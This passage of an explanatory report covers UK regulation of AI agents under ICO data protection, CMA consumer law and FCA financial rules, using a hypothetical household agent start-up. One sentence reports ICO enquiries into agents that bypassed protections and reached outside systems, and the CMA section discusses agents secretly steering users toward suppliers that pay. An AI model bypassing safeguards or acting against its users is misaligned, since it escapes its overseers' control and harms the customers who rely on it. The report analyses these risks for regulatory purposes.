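But the ICO doesn't ask for a human to check every action, and most of an agent's actions are not significant decisions. Suppose the start-up has 400,000 customers, each of whom switches energy tariff once a year and orders groceries once a week. If a review takes five minutes and an employee works 1,600 hours a year, about 21 people could review every switch. Reviewing every grocery order would take more than 1,000 people. The law requires much more of the start-up for the switches than for the groceries,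 and the start-up could afford to review the switches.

The start-up can also choose not to review switches beforehand, provided it offers the four safeguards. Later review protects the customer only if someone can undo the mistake. A human can usually sort out a bad energy contract a week later, at some cost, but nobody can take back a medical letter the agent has sent to a stranger. The objection is therefore strongest against relying on later review for irreversible actions, and the start-up should make the agent ask before it takes any.

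### What a breach could cost

The most serious breaches of the UK GDPR include breaking its basic principles, processing personal data without a lawful basis and denying people their rights. The maximum fine for these is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Four per cent of the start-up's £40 million turnover is £1.6 million, so its maximum fine is £17.5 million, nearly 44% of its annual turnover. The 4% figure is higher only for companies with a turnover above £437.5 million.

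A lower maximum fine of £8.7 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher, applies to breaches such as failing to carry out a required impact assessment. The start-up's maximum would be £8.7 million, because 2% of its turnover is £800,000.

Any fine has to be proportionate, so one bad tariff switch would not bring a penalty close to the maximum. The ICO would consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected and what the company did about it. A design fault that exposed every customer's inbox could bring a much larger fine. The ICO could also order the start-up to stop using customers' emails, which might hurt it more than a fine because the agent needs them to work.

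### The ICO's four futures

The January Tech Futures report came out of the AI and biometrics strategy that the ICO published in June 2025. In the report's *Introduction*, the ICO describes it as early thinking, not guidance or a statement of formal regulatory expectations. Most of the risks the ICO names also arise in the tariff switch, including unclear responsibility, overly broad purposes, excessive access and inferred sensitive data. The ICO also warns that personal assistants could gather so much information in one place that they increase the risk of surveillance and data breaches.

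Because nobody knew how quickly agents would improve or spread, the ICO's *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI* described four possible situations over the next two to five years, each with a different main source of harm.

| Scenario | Adoption | Capability | Main source of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce, simple agents | Low | Low | A few organisations give agents jobs they cannot do reliably |
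| Just good enough to be everywhere | High | Low | Agents make frequent mistakes and leak or invent personal data |
| Agents in waiting | Low | High | People misuse effective agents to intrude on others |
| Ubiquitous agents | High | High | Agents work as intended but invade privacy |

The misread energy bill fits the second scenario. In the fourth, the agent would read the bill correctly, and the concern would be how much else it knew about the household.

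Language models' progress hasn't slowed, although some of the people the ICO interviewed expected it to slow or stop in the short to medium term. By October the ICO was making enquiries of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about reports that agents had bypassed protections and, in some cases, reached outside systems. The two high-capability scenarios therefore look more relevant than they did in January, but they also assumed that developers would have made progress in controlling their agents, and the reports cast doubt on that.

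The report is hopeful about design. The ICO found that an agent's architecture affects both how the law applies and how easily people can use their rights, and it named five kinds of innovation it would like to see:

- agents built to comply with data protection law
- controls over what agents can access and do
- agents that help people manage their own privacy
- agents that help organisations govern the information they hold
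- ways to benchmark and evaluate agentic systems

Some of the people it consulted also expected privacy-focused agents that run on the user's own device. A household agent of that kind could read the customer's inbox on her phone and send only the details needed for a quote. The start-up would then hold much less data that it could lose, misuse or have to erase.

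## Meeting consumer law when agents sell or shop

Consumer law governs how businesses treat their customers. A shop may use an agent to advise customers and handle refunds, or a customer may use one to shop. The rules are based on the assumption that a person reads the offer and decides whether to buy, so they work much as usual when the shop uses the agent but are much harder to apply when the customer does.

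### The rules on unfair trading

The main statute is the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair trading took effect on 6 April 2025. They cover anything a trader does, or fails to do, in promoting or supplying a product to a consumer, even if the product is another trader's. According to the CMA's guidance *Unfair commercial practices*, the rules apply even to a single act, including one after the sale. One wrong answer from an agent about a refund could therefore break the law.

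The Act prohibits four kinds of conduct if they are likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a product that she would not otherwise have taken:

- misleading actions, such as giving false information, or presenting true information deceptively
- misleading omissions, which include giving important information too late, unclearly or where the consumer is unlikely to see it
- aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence
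- a lack of professional diligence, meaning less skill and care than honest practice or good faith in the trade requires

The average consumer is a legal construct, so the CMA doesn't have to find anyone who was deceived. If a trader could reasonably have foreseen that a practice would affect a vulnerable group, the test uses an average member of that group. The consumer decisions covered include clicking through to a website and giving up on a refund, as well as making a purchase. One factor in deciding whether a practice is aggressive is whether customers must take "onerous or disproportionate action" to exercise their rights. A customer service agent that made people argue through ten rounds of chat before it cancelled a contract might well meet that description.

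The Act bans 32 practices, including fake reviews, whatever their effect on consumers. A trader that presents a product and its price so that a consumer can decide whether to buy must also give information such as the total price, the seller's identity and any right to cancel.

The CMA can fine a business up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *CMA consumer protection and greenwashing practical guide for brands*. The AA, which owns two driving schools, received the first consumer law fine under the new regime on 15 April 2026, as DLA Piper's *The AA agrees a fine in the first CMA consumer protection enforcement* (2026) reports. It had left a compulsory £3 booking fee out of the price that customers saw first. Kent's *Driving away drip pricing* reports that the AA had to pay £4.2 million and refund more than £760,000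 to over 80,000 learner drivers.

Cochrane (2026), the CMA's head of consumer protection, wrote in *Direct consumer enforcement* that the CMA had opened 20 investigations under these powers by mid-October. One concerns how Microsoft told subscribers about changes to Microsoft 365, including the addition of its AI assistant Copilot. None of the investigations she listed concerns what an agent itself told or sold a customer, so companies don't yet have a decided case to guide them.

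### When a business uses an agent

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance published on 9 March 2026, makes a business responsible for its agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A contract with the supplier can set who bears any losses, but it doesn't remove the business's own liability to regulators, as SCL's *When AI Acts* points out.

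The CMA recommends that businesses tell customers about their agent, train it to comply with the law, monitor it, and refine it quickly when something goes wrong. For example, an online pet shop whose agent answers questions and decides refund requests could easily get any of these steps wrong.

The CMA does not require a label on every agent, but a business should tell customers they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. A shop might call its agent Sophie and give it a photograph of a smiling woman. A customer who is refused a refund could then assume that a member of staff has considered her case, and give up. The shop should drop the photograph, label the agent and offer a way to reach a person. It should also avoid exaggerating what the agent can do.

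Suppose a customer changes her mind about a cat bed ten days after it arrives, and the shop's agent tells her that the deadline was seven days. Under the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, she normally has 14 days from delivery to cancel an online purchase of goods. The agent has given false information that could stop her from using her rights, which is a misleading action. To train the agent, the shop should have given it the statutory rules as well as the shop's own terms, and tested it before launch on cancellation requests made on days 13, 14 and 15. It should also have tested it on requests about faulty goods, which have different rules. If the shop bought the agent ready-made, it needed to check that the supplier had done this training and testing.

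**Monitor.** In November the shop extends its returns period for Christmas presents to 60 days, but the agent sometimes applies the old deadline. Few customers complain, because most believe what it tells them. In the CMA's version of this example, someone with suitable experience regularly reads the agent's conversations and checks that its decisions reflect the request, the time limits and the amounts due. The shop would do well to read a larger share of the refusals than of the approvals, since customers rarely query a refund.

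**Refine.** The shop finds the fault and schedules a correction for the next monthly update. If the agent wrongly refuses 20 people a day, about 600 more will lose out before then. The CMA expects a business to act quickly, for example by changing the agent's instructions or workflow, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. Until the correction is ready, the shop could pass all refund requests to staff. It should also go back to the customers it wrongly turned away, because correcting the prompt won't help them.

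These steps are guidance, so the CMA could not fine the shop merely for skipping one. But a shop that had never tested its refund agent would struggle to argue that it had shown professional diligence.

### When the agent works for the customer

On the same day the CMA published a research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), which looks further ahead to agents that shop for people. These agents could benefit consumers considerably. Comparing tariffs and cancelling unused subscriptions take time and patience, so households with little of either often pay more. An agent could do this work continuously, and vulnerable customers might gain the most.

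The CMA's main worry is that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" if its supplier profits from steering it. The customer might never notice, because she has little to compare a highly personalised recommendation with. For example, the household agent could save her £50 on energy without choosing the cheapest tariff, and she would probably be pleased with the saving.

A faithful agent can also make mistakes, and it may spend the customer's money before she notices. The CMA also expects some people to rely on agents too much. After fifty correct grocery orders, for example, a customer may stop reading the receipts and miss the first wrong order. The paper suggests clear limits, prompts and ways to override the agent, but a customer who has stopped reading receipts may also approve prompts without reading them.

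The CMA offers little evidence about how common these problems are, and its paper does not measure how often shopping agents steer their users or buy the wrong thing. The paper has three footnoted sources. A 1995 AI textbook and a law firm's note support its description of agents, and an IBM consumer survey supports a statement that fully autonomous consumer uses were still limited. For the unreliability of agents, the paper refers to unnamed "industry analysis". The risks are still plausible, and some follow from well-known problems with language models and online sales.

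Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) said suppliers of such products should make customers aware of an agent's limitations at sign-up and explain during use what follows from giving it more access or autonomy. It also said that customers must be able to control the agent easily, and that the terms have to match the marketing, with no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong. After several weeks of talks with the CMA, Meta changed its terms to make them fairer, though the CMA did not specify the changes.

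The start-up behind the household agent is in the same position as Meta because it is a trader supplying a service to consumers. The March guidance also gives a closely matching example, a deal comparison service run by an AI agent. If the household agent checks only nine energy suppliers, the start-up must say so clearly and prominently. It must also disclose how the agent ranks the offers and any links it has with the suppliers. If the start-up charges a subscription, further rules due in January 2027 will require clearer information and make it easier to cancel.

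### Who reads the page?

The pet shop has its own duties when the household agent buys from it. Under the 2013 Regulations, an online seller must give the consumer certain information immediately before she orders, including the price and the main features of the product. The seller must also ensure that she explicitly acknowledges that she will have to pay, usually by pressing a button marked "Buy now" or similar. Without that acknowledgement, the order does not bind her.

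CMS's *AI shopping agents* distinguishes agents that help with shopping from agents that complete the purchase. Agents that only help cause few difficulties. If the household agent finds a £30 cat bed and asks the customer whether to buy it, it can show her the information and let her place the order herself. The start-up then has its own duties, because it is presenting a product and a price. It may break the 2024 Act if its agent leaves out the seller's identity or the right to cancel, even if no one is harmed.

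If the agent buys without asking the customer, she may never read the shop's page. CMS suggests that regulators might accept this if the seller gives the information to the agent. That would make some sense if the customer had sent another person to shop for her, because a person can act as her agent in law. But software has no legal personality, and Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* treats it as an open question whether an AI agent is an "agent" in the legal sense.

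Read literally, the 2024 Act could make every sale to an agent a misleading omission, which would be strange. Information counts as omitted if the trader provides it in a way that makes the consumer unlikely to see it, and a customer who has delegated her shopping is unlikely to see anything on the page. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) explains that the shop may not even know an agent is involved, especially if the agent works inside the customer's own browser. A court would probably accept a clear, ordinary web page as sufficient, but no court has yet had to decide.

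It is also unsettled who has been misled when a shop deceives the agent. For example, the household agent might buy a product because of a false claim in text that only software reads. The customer never saw the claim, so it cannot have influenced her in the usual way. The CMA could argue that the claim still caused her decision to buy, which she made through a tool.

Rules that don't depend on the average consumer's decisions avoid much of this difficulty. If a seller leaves a compulsory fee out of its price, as the AA did, the CMA doesn't need to work out whether the omission would have changed a person's or an AI agent's decision.

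### A £300 mistake

Suppose the customer asks the household agent to buy 30 tins of cat food, which should cost £15. The agent confuses tins with cases and orders 30 cases of 20 tins at £10 a case. She receives 600 tins and a bill for £300, the most the agent may spend in a month without asking her.

She is probably bound by the purchase. English contract law generally looks at what each side appeared to agree to, and the shop received a normal order from her account with a valid payment. It could not see that she had asked the software for 30 tins. A mistake would help her only if the shop knew about it or clearly should have known, and some people, such as breeders, buy cat food in bulk. She could argue that she never acknowledged the obligation to pay, because software pressed the button. The shop would reply that it had labelled the button properly and that she had authorised the software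 to use it. The shop's argument seems stronger, since otherwise customers could disown even the purchases their agents made correctly.

The spending limit might not have protected her either. If the bill had been £310, the agent would have exceeded its authority, but the shop would not have known about the limit. This is one reason for agents to carry proof of what their users have allowed, as Loosemore proposes. A shop that had seen a £300 limit and still accepted a £310 order would have a much weaker case for holding her to it.

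She can cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, and the shop must refund the £300 and its standard delivery charge. She normally pays to return the goods, which might cost £60 for a quarter of a tonne of cat food. But if the shop never told her that she would have to pay for returns, the shop must pay. If it didn't tell her about the right to cancel, she may have up to a year longer to use it. Who pays the £60 could therefore depend on whether telling the agent counts as telling the customer. A confirmation email helps the shop limit the cancellation period, although the household agent may read and file that too.

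The right to cancel would not have covered £300 of fresh salmon, because it excludes goods that spoil quickly. Her bank may not help either, if it considers that she authorised the payment. She would have to turn to the start-up, which must provide its service with reasonable care and skill under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. According to CMS, a term excluding all its liability would be unfair and unenforceable. How much she could recover for a software fault depends on wider rules about liability.

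The mistaken order does not by itself show that the start-up traded unfairly. The start-up told her nothing false before the agent bought the tins, and she made no new decision that it could have distorted. The CMA would look at what led her to sign up and allow £300 of spending. If the start-up had advertised an agent that "never gets your shopping wrong", or knew that the agent often confused pack sizes and did not say so, it could have broken the law.

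In that case its maximum fine would be £4 million, 10% of its £40 million turnover. The £300,000 alternative matters only to businesses with a turnover below £3 million. The CMA would be very unlikely to impose the maximum for one delivery of cat food, but a design fault usually affects more than one customer. If 2% of the start-up's 400,000 customers each suffered a £300 mistake, they would have spent £2.4 million on things they didn't want. The CMA could order the start-up to compensate them on top of any fine.

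### Does existing law protect people who delegate?

The CMA thinks that consumer and competition law already provide "a strong foundation", and that sweeping regulation could hold back innovation. Relying on existing law lets it act without waiting for Parliament, and the Act's definitions are broad enough to cover agents and their suppliers. The Muse talks show that it can get a very large company to change its terms before launch. But the CMA acknowledges in its March paper that agents raise questions about whether the current tools and frameworks are fit for purpose.

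Malloch and Rust (2026), in *Custobots and consumer law*, question whether tests designed around human behaviour will still be appropriate when customers' agents deal with sellers' agents. They point out that an agent may hide who its user is, which would make it harder to apply the protection for vulnerable consumers. A shop that sees only software can't easily foresee that the customer is elderly or recently bereaved, but the agent's supplier often could if it reads the customer's email. That is a good reason to place more of the responsibility on the supplier.

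Consumer advocates in the United States doubt that agents will serve their users. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* warns that agents are ideal for surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses what it knows about a person to set that person's price. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents and wants agents to operate like fiduciaries, who must put the interests of the people they act for first.

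The 2024 Act contains no such general duty. It requires the start-up to disclose commission from energy suppliers, but it doesn't forbid it from taking commission or recommending the supplier that pays the most. Disclosure protects customers who read it and compare offers themselves much more than it protects those who bought an agent to avoid that work.

Customers also have limited means of enforcing the law themselves. The Act provides for new private rights to cancel a contract, get a discount or claim damages, but these were not in force in April 2026. Business Companion, a guidance service for traders, directs consumers to the older 2008 Regulations for now. Both sets of rights cover misleading actions and aggressive practices, but not misleading omissions. A customer could therefore have a claim if her agent gave false information about a tariff. If it did not disclose a commission,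 she might have to rely on the CMA or her local trading standards office, unless she could show that the overall presentation was deceptive.

The doubters are right about loyalty, though they have no more data than the CMA on how often agents act against their users' interests. Existing law deals reasonably well with false claims and hidden charges, and the right to cancel limits the damage from many bad purchases. But the law leaves a customer exposed if she ignores a conflict of interest that her agent's supplier has disclosed. The start-up could close that gap for its own customers by promising to choose the best available deal regardless of commission. If it broke that promise, the CMA could treat the promise as a misleading action.

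## Getting authorised and testing an agent in financial services

A company can launch a shopping agent in Britain without a licence, but it needs the FCA's permission before it carries on some financial activities. Doing so without permission can be a criminal offence. The regulatory perimeter separates activities that need FCA authorisation from those that do not, and adding a single function to an agent can bring it inside the perimeter.

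### Where the perimeter runs

Parliament and the Treasury decide which activities the FCA regulates (its "perimeter"), and the FCA can only recommend changes. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review that the FCA's board commissioned from FCA executive director Sheldon Mills, summarises the test for authorisation. Any company, whether it is a bank, a technology company or a dentist, needs authorisation if it carries on a specified activity, in relation to a specified product, "by way of business", which means continuously and for commercial purposes.

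The FCA said in November that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). The activities most likely to bring an agent under regulation are financial advice, credit broking, financial promotions and payment services.

Regulated advice is a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. An agent is giving information if it explains how investment funds work, but it is giving advice if it looks at a customer's savings and tells her to put £5,000 into a particular fund. Targeted support falls between the two. It allows an authorised firm to recommend pensions or investments to a group of customers with something in common, such as people in their forties who keep all their savings in cash.

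Credit broking includes introducing a customer to a lender. A provider doesn't need permission for its agent to calculate what a £1,000 loan would cost at 25% interest. But if the agent sends the customer's details to a lender so that she can borrow the money, the provider is probably a credit broker.

A financial promotion is an invitation or inducement to take up an investment or certain other financial products. "Open an account with this broker today and get £50" is a promotion, but a neutral answer about past returns on shares isn't. An unauthorised company may communicate a promotion if an authorised firm has approved it, but approval is hard to arrange for an agent that writes new sentences for every customer.

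An agent's provider needs permission to provide payment services if the agent instructs a customer's bank to pay an £80 bill, but not if it only reminds her about the bill and opens her banking app.

It is harder to tell whether providers of general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT need authorisation. A customer might tell an assistant about her debts and pension over several months and then ask what to do. The answer could read like a personal recommendation, although the company never set out to sell financial advice. Mills thought the FCA needed to examine how the "by way of business" test applies to such tools. The FCA expects providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information and to back them with operational safeguards. A disclaimer would be a weak defence by itself, because the need for authorisation depends on what the agent does.

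A product can also cross the perimeter after launch. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an application that at first only presents financial information and later gains regulated functions. Developers often add tools to agents, so they should check before each addition whether it would take the product across the perimeter.

### Which of the household agent's features need authorisation

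The household agent already has two features that probably need the FCA's permission, and several obvious additions would need it too.

| Feature | FCA permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finds bills in the customer's email | No | This is not a financial activity |
| Recommends and switches energy tariffs | No | An energy contract is not a regulated financial product |
| Orders groceries | No, for the order itself | This is ordinary shopping |
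| Reads balances and transactions from the bank | Yes | Account information service |
| Instructs the bank to pay | Yes | Payment initiation service |
| *Possible addition:* recommends and switches home insurance | Yes | Advising on and arranging insurance |
| *Possible addition:* finds a loan to cover a large bill | Yes | Credit broking |

A company that only reads account data can register with the FCA, which is a lighter process than full authorisation. Initiating payments requires full authorisation. The £300 monthly limit makes no difference, because the definition of a payment service has no minimum amount.

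How the agent pays affects whether the start-up is providing a payment service. If the agent gives an energy supplier the customer's details for a direct debit, the supplier collects the money, so the start-up probably isn't providing one. The position is less clear if the agent enters a saved card number at a supermarket's checkout, so the start-up should ask the FCA's pre-application service before launch.

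The agent might also cause the start-up to carry out a regulated activity by accident. For example, if a checkout offers to split a £90 grocery bill into three payments and the agent accepts because the customer's balance is low, the start-up could have introduced her to a lender. The start-up should block credit options in the software rather than rely on the model to recognise them.

The start-up could launch first with a version that reads email, switches tariffs and leaves the customer to make payments in her own banking app. It could also use an authorised open banking company to supply account data and payments, though it should confirm with the FCA that its own part would then fall outside the perimeter. Waiting for its own authorisation would take longer but give it more control over the product.

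### What the Consumer Duty requires

The Consumer Duty requires authorised firms to deliver good outcomes. To do this, a firm must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give retail customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. The FCA groups the outcomes under products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support.

Suppose a lender uses an agent to agree repayment plans with borrowers who have fallen behind. Besides showing that the agent followed its instructions, the lender has to find out whether borrowers understand the plans and can afford them, and whether any borrowers are paying more without getting anything extra. A borrower who is confused or distressed may also need to reach a person. If a quarter of the agent's plans failed within three months, compared with a tenth of those that staff arranged, the lender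 would need to find out why and fix the problem.

Mills found that the Duty works well when AI recommends and a person decides. It becomes harder to apply as customers delegate more, because one-off consent may not cover thousands of small decisions, and customers may lose money before they notice. His five-level scale classifies systems by what the person does. At the top level, the AI acts within limits set in advance and the person monitors the results, which is how the household agent works below £300 a month. The agent therefore ranks higher on this scale than on the DRCF's, at the level where Mills thought the Duty would be hardest to apply.

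The start-up could produce some of the evidence itself, such as a monthly statement showing each payment, the reason for it and the cheapest alternative the agent rejected. It would also have to check whether customers who never open their statements get worse results than those who do.

### A named person for every agent

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes individuals answerable for what happens in their part of a firm. Each senior manager needs the FCA's approval and has a Statement of Responsibilities that lists what she is accountable for. The FCA can act against her personally if the firm breaks a rule in her area and the FCA shows that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Certification covers less senior staff whose jobs could cause significant harm, and the firm must check every year that they are fit for their roles. Software can't hold either kind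 of position because it has no legal personality.

A firm keeps this responsibility when it buys an agent from a supplier. For both bought and in-house systems, the FCA expects the firm to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and what controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress.

Suppose the lender bought its repayment agent, and the lender's chief operating officer is the responsible senior manager. In March the supplier updates the underlying model, and the agent starts proposing plans that borrowers can't afford. The FCA would look at what she had arranged beforehand, such as a contract that required notice of updates, a test of each new version, an alert when plans began to fail, and a way to switch the agent off. The unaffordable plans alone would not make her liable, but if she had signed the contract and asked nothing more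 about the agent for a year, she would struggle to show that she had taken reasonable steps.

None of the firms that responded to Mills wanted to change this model of accountability, but many were unsure how to comply with it as they automated more. He concluded that responsibility would remain clear at the highest level of autonomy but would be harder to exercise. An executive could be accountable for thousands of decisions a day and have little practical control over any of them.

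The start-up might fall outside the regime, which has traditionally covered firms authorised under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 but not companies that only have permission to provide payment services. The Consumer Duty would still apply, and the start-up would still benefit from naming one executive who is accountable for the agent.

### What the FCA expects of agents

The FCA set out its expectations for AI on 24 November. It was mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the regulator's warning that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". A customer who asks the same agent to explain mortgages and then to apply for one may not know when her legal protections begin. The FCA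 also told firms to communicate transparently, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026).

Banks and other firms have to prepare for their customers' agents as well as their own. If the household agent contacts a bank about a disputed charge, the bank should be able to tell that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It also needs to know how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet it controls, and what liabilities they would take on. Albu reports no general instruction to accept or refuse such payments, so a customer's agent may work with one firm and not another.

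In separate guidance for consumers, the FCA described several ways to authorise an agent, including approving each transaction and setting limits in advance. It also encouraged people to find out what protection they would have if a transaction went wrong, and to think about what information they share.

The FCA's more detailed guidance for firms began with *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement published on 19 October. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in an article republished as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), identified three main subjects in the guidance: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Latham & Watkins expected closer supervision, so it advised firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the FCA's examples and keep evidence of how they meet the regulator's expectations.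 *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported on 30 November that the FCA had outlined good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

The household agent's £300 limit should count in its favour, especially if the customer can lower or withdraw it at any time. The start-up should enforce the limit outside the model, as with the agent's access to data, because the model could add up the month's spending wrongly.

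Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep its important services running during a disruption. If the start-up's model supplier had an outage on a day when 10,000 customers had bills to pay, the start-up would need another way to make the payments, or would at least need to warn customers in time for them to pay the bills themselves.

### How much firms delegate to agents

Most financial firms that answered the regulators' latest detailed survey use agents, but very few let them act freely. The Bank of England carried out the survey with the FCA and published it as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey, which included the questions about agents.

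Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The firms mostly used them to support decisions. Some 46% had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive work such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, so few established firms have tried what the household agent would do.

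The survey covers only the firms that answered it, so it may not represent the whole industry. The share of respondents using AI rose from 75% in 2024 to 86% in 2026, but the regulators cautioned that the two surveys differed in respondents and scope.

Although 94% of full respondents had a firm-wide AI policy, principles or standards, only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported testing for leaks or reviewing systems periodically. Even with a policy, a senior manager would find it hard to show reasonable steps or good customer outcomes without monitoring. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% in 2024, and 34% of respondents said limited transparency into external systems was holding back their use. Many senior managers may therefore be responsible for systems their firms can't fully inspect.

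### The two testing schemes

The FCA's AI Lab runs two schemes for companies at different stages. One, the Supercharged Sandbox, is for companies that are still experimenting. The FCA developed it with the chip maker NVIDIA (Araullo, *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services*). Participants get computing power, data and technical support to test whether an idea works before any customer depends on it.

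AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use AI in UK financial markets. FCA staff and the FCA's technical partner, Advai, help them develop, assess and deploy their systems. Credit Connect's *FCA launches new AI testing initiative* (2025) named the first participants as Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. They were working on questions such as how to evaluate a system, monitor it in use and manage its risks. Their AI applications included debt resolution, financial advice, complaints, and help with spending and saving.

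The start-up could use both schemes in turn. In the sandbox, it could run the household agent on thousands of invented households and see how often the agent paid the wrong amount or paid twice. Once the start-up had permission to make payments, it could apply for live testing with a few hundred real customers and a limit of, say, £50 a month. It could raise the limit if the results were good.

Neither scheme replaces authorisation or exempts a firm from the Consumer Duty. If the agent paid a real customer's £80 bill twice during live testing, the start-up would still have to put the mistake right. The Supercharged Sandbox mainly provides technical resources, not relief from the rules. A place in either scheme might help a senior manager show that she took testing seriously, but it doesn't certify that the product is safe.

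The FCA drew on both schemes for its collection of good and poor practice. These examples help firms design controls, but they are weak evidence of how well the schemes work because they don't measure how often tested systems failed or whether customers fared better. However, firms told the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, at meetings in late 2025 that they preferred the FCA's schemes and saw no immediate need for a separate PRA sandbox, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

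### The Mills Review

The FCA launched the Mills Review in January 2026 to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. The review did not cover wholesale markets, as Ropes & Gray's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* explained. Mills received 140 written submissions, held meetings and roundtables, and commissioned consumer research. He published his report on 6 July.

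For the main survey, Yonder Consulting questioned 5,026 bank account holders online between 21 and 29 April. Of those who did any personal finance tasks, 16% used AI to help. The share was 20% among people reviewing investments, the highest for any task, but only 7% among those dealing with bills and subscriptions, which is the household agent's market. A fifth of all respondents said they were likely to use AI that acts autonomously within goals they had set, but only 13% would give AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, and 24% said nothing would persuade them to use AI in financial services. Most people have never tried these products, so their answers are a rough guide to what customers will do. An online panel also tends to miss people who rarely use the internet.

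Mills described four shifts in the market. Firms would use AI in almost every function, and customers would let agents handle more of their finances. Whoever controlled those agents could gain power over which products customers see. AI would also make fraud and cyber attacks faster and cheaper, while giving firms and regulators better defences. He suggested that agents could move savings continuously in search of better rates, which might change how banks price their accounts. About £300 billion is held in low-interest accounts, so if agents moved a tenth of it, banks would have to replace £30 billion or pay higher rates to keep it.

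His seven recommendations were for the FCA to:

- review the perimeter within three to six months, looking especially at general-purpose AI tools that people use for financial decisions
- coordinate more closely with other authorities, including AISI, and consider a joint plan for AI incidents that affect many firms
- monitor the move towards autonomous systems and clarify how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime apply
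- expand the AI Lab so that the FCA can assess models itself
- lead work on a trusted framework for agents, covering their identity, authority and accountability
- use AI agents in its own supervision, with human supervisors still making the key decisions
- develop a public-interest AI service to improve people's financial capability

The perimeter review matters most for companies such as the start-up. Mills's timetable puts it between early October 2026 and early January 2027. He also suggested that the FCA ask for direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act to act against some harmful conduct outside the perimeter. Latham & Watkins reported that the FCA was building the recommendations into its current work, citing *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a 2026 speech by Jessica Rusu, the regulator's chief data, information and intelligence officer.

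Mills concluded that the regulatory framework was sound and needed gradual adaptation. He says in his foreword that he helped to build the Consumer Duty, so he was partly judging his own work. His analysis gives more cause for concern than his conclusion does, because it shows that AI puts pressure on the regulatory perimeter as soon as it makes personalised recommendations, even before it takes any action.

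### Principles or firmer guidance

The FCA reaffirmed in June that it did not intend to write rules specifically for AI, according to the accountancy firm Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*. Its approach is based on outcomes, so the same duties apply whether a person, a simple program or an agent deals with the customer. The speed of change supports this approach, because detailed rules written for earlier systems would soon have needed rewriting. Mills cites research showing that in March 2024 leading models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes about half the time. By February 2026, they had the same success rate on tasks that take a person 12 hours.

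Parliament's Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the financial regulators, was much more critical. It found that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were exposing the public and the financial system to "potentially serious harm", according to Maddock-Jones's *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*. Firms had "little practical clarity", and the committee wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see".

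The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests, because the committee asked for guidance on existing rules. Firms at the PRA's meetings also saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* attributes the difficulty to how accessible, consistent and practical the regulators' support is.

The FCA published its October guidance before the committee's deadline, but guidance by example works best for situations the regulator has already seen. Only about two of the 105 firms in the full survey had given agents broad autonomy, so the FCA has the least experience of the agents that raise the hardest questions. It could still explain now what reasonable steps a senior manager should take before buying an agent, when its supplier updates it and when it starts to fail. Those answers depend much less on the latest model, and the FCA's planned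 Agentic Policy Sprint with firms, policymakers and technology providers would be a good place to work them out.

Better guidance on the Consumer Duty would do little for customers who rely on companies outside the FCA's perimeter, such as providers of unregulated chatbots. The Duty doesn't bind these companies, and the FCA can't extend the perimeter by itself. Consumer law might help some of these customers. Only 40% of the people in Mills's survey knew that they would have no formal route to redress if financial advice from a general-purpose AI service went wrong.

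## Letting an agent into bank accounts and other customer data

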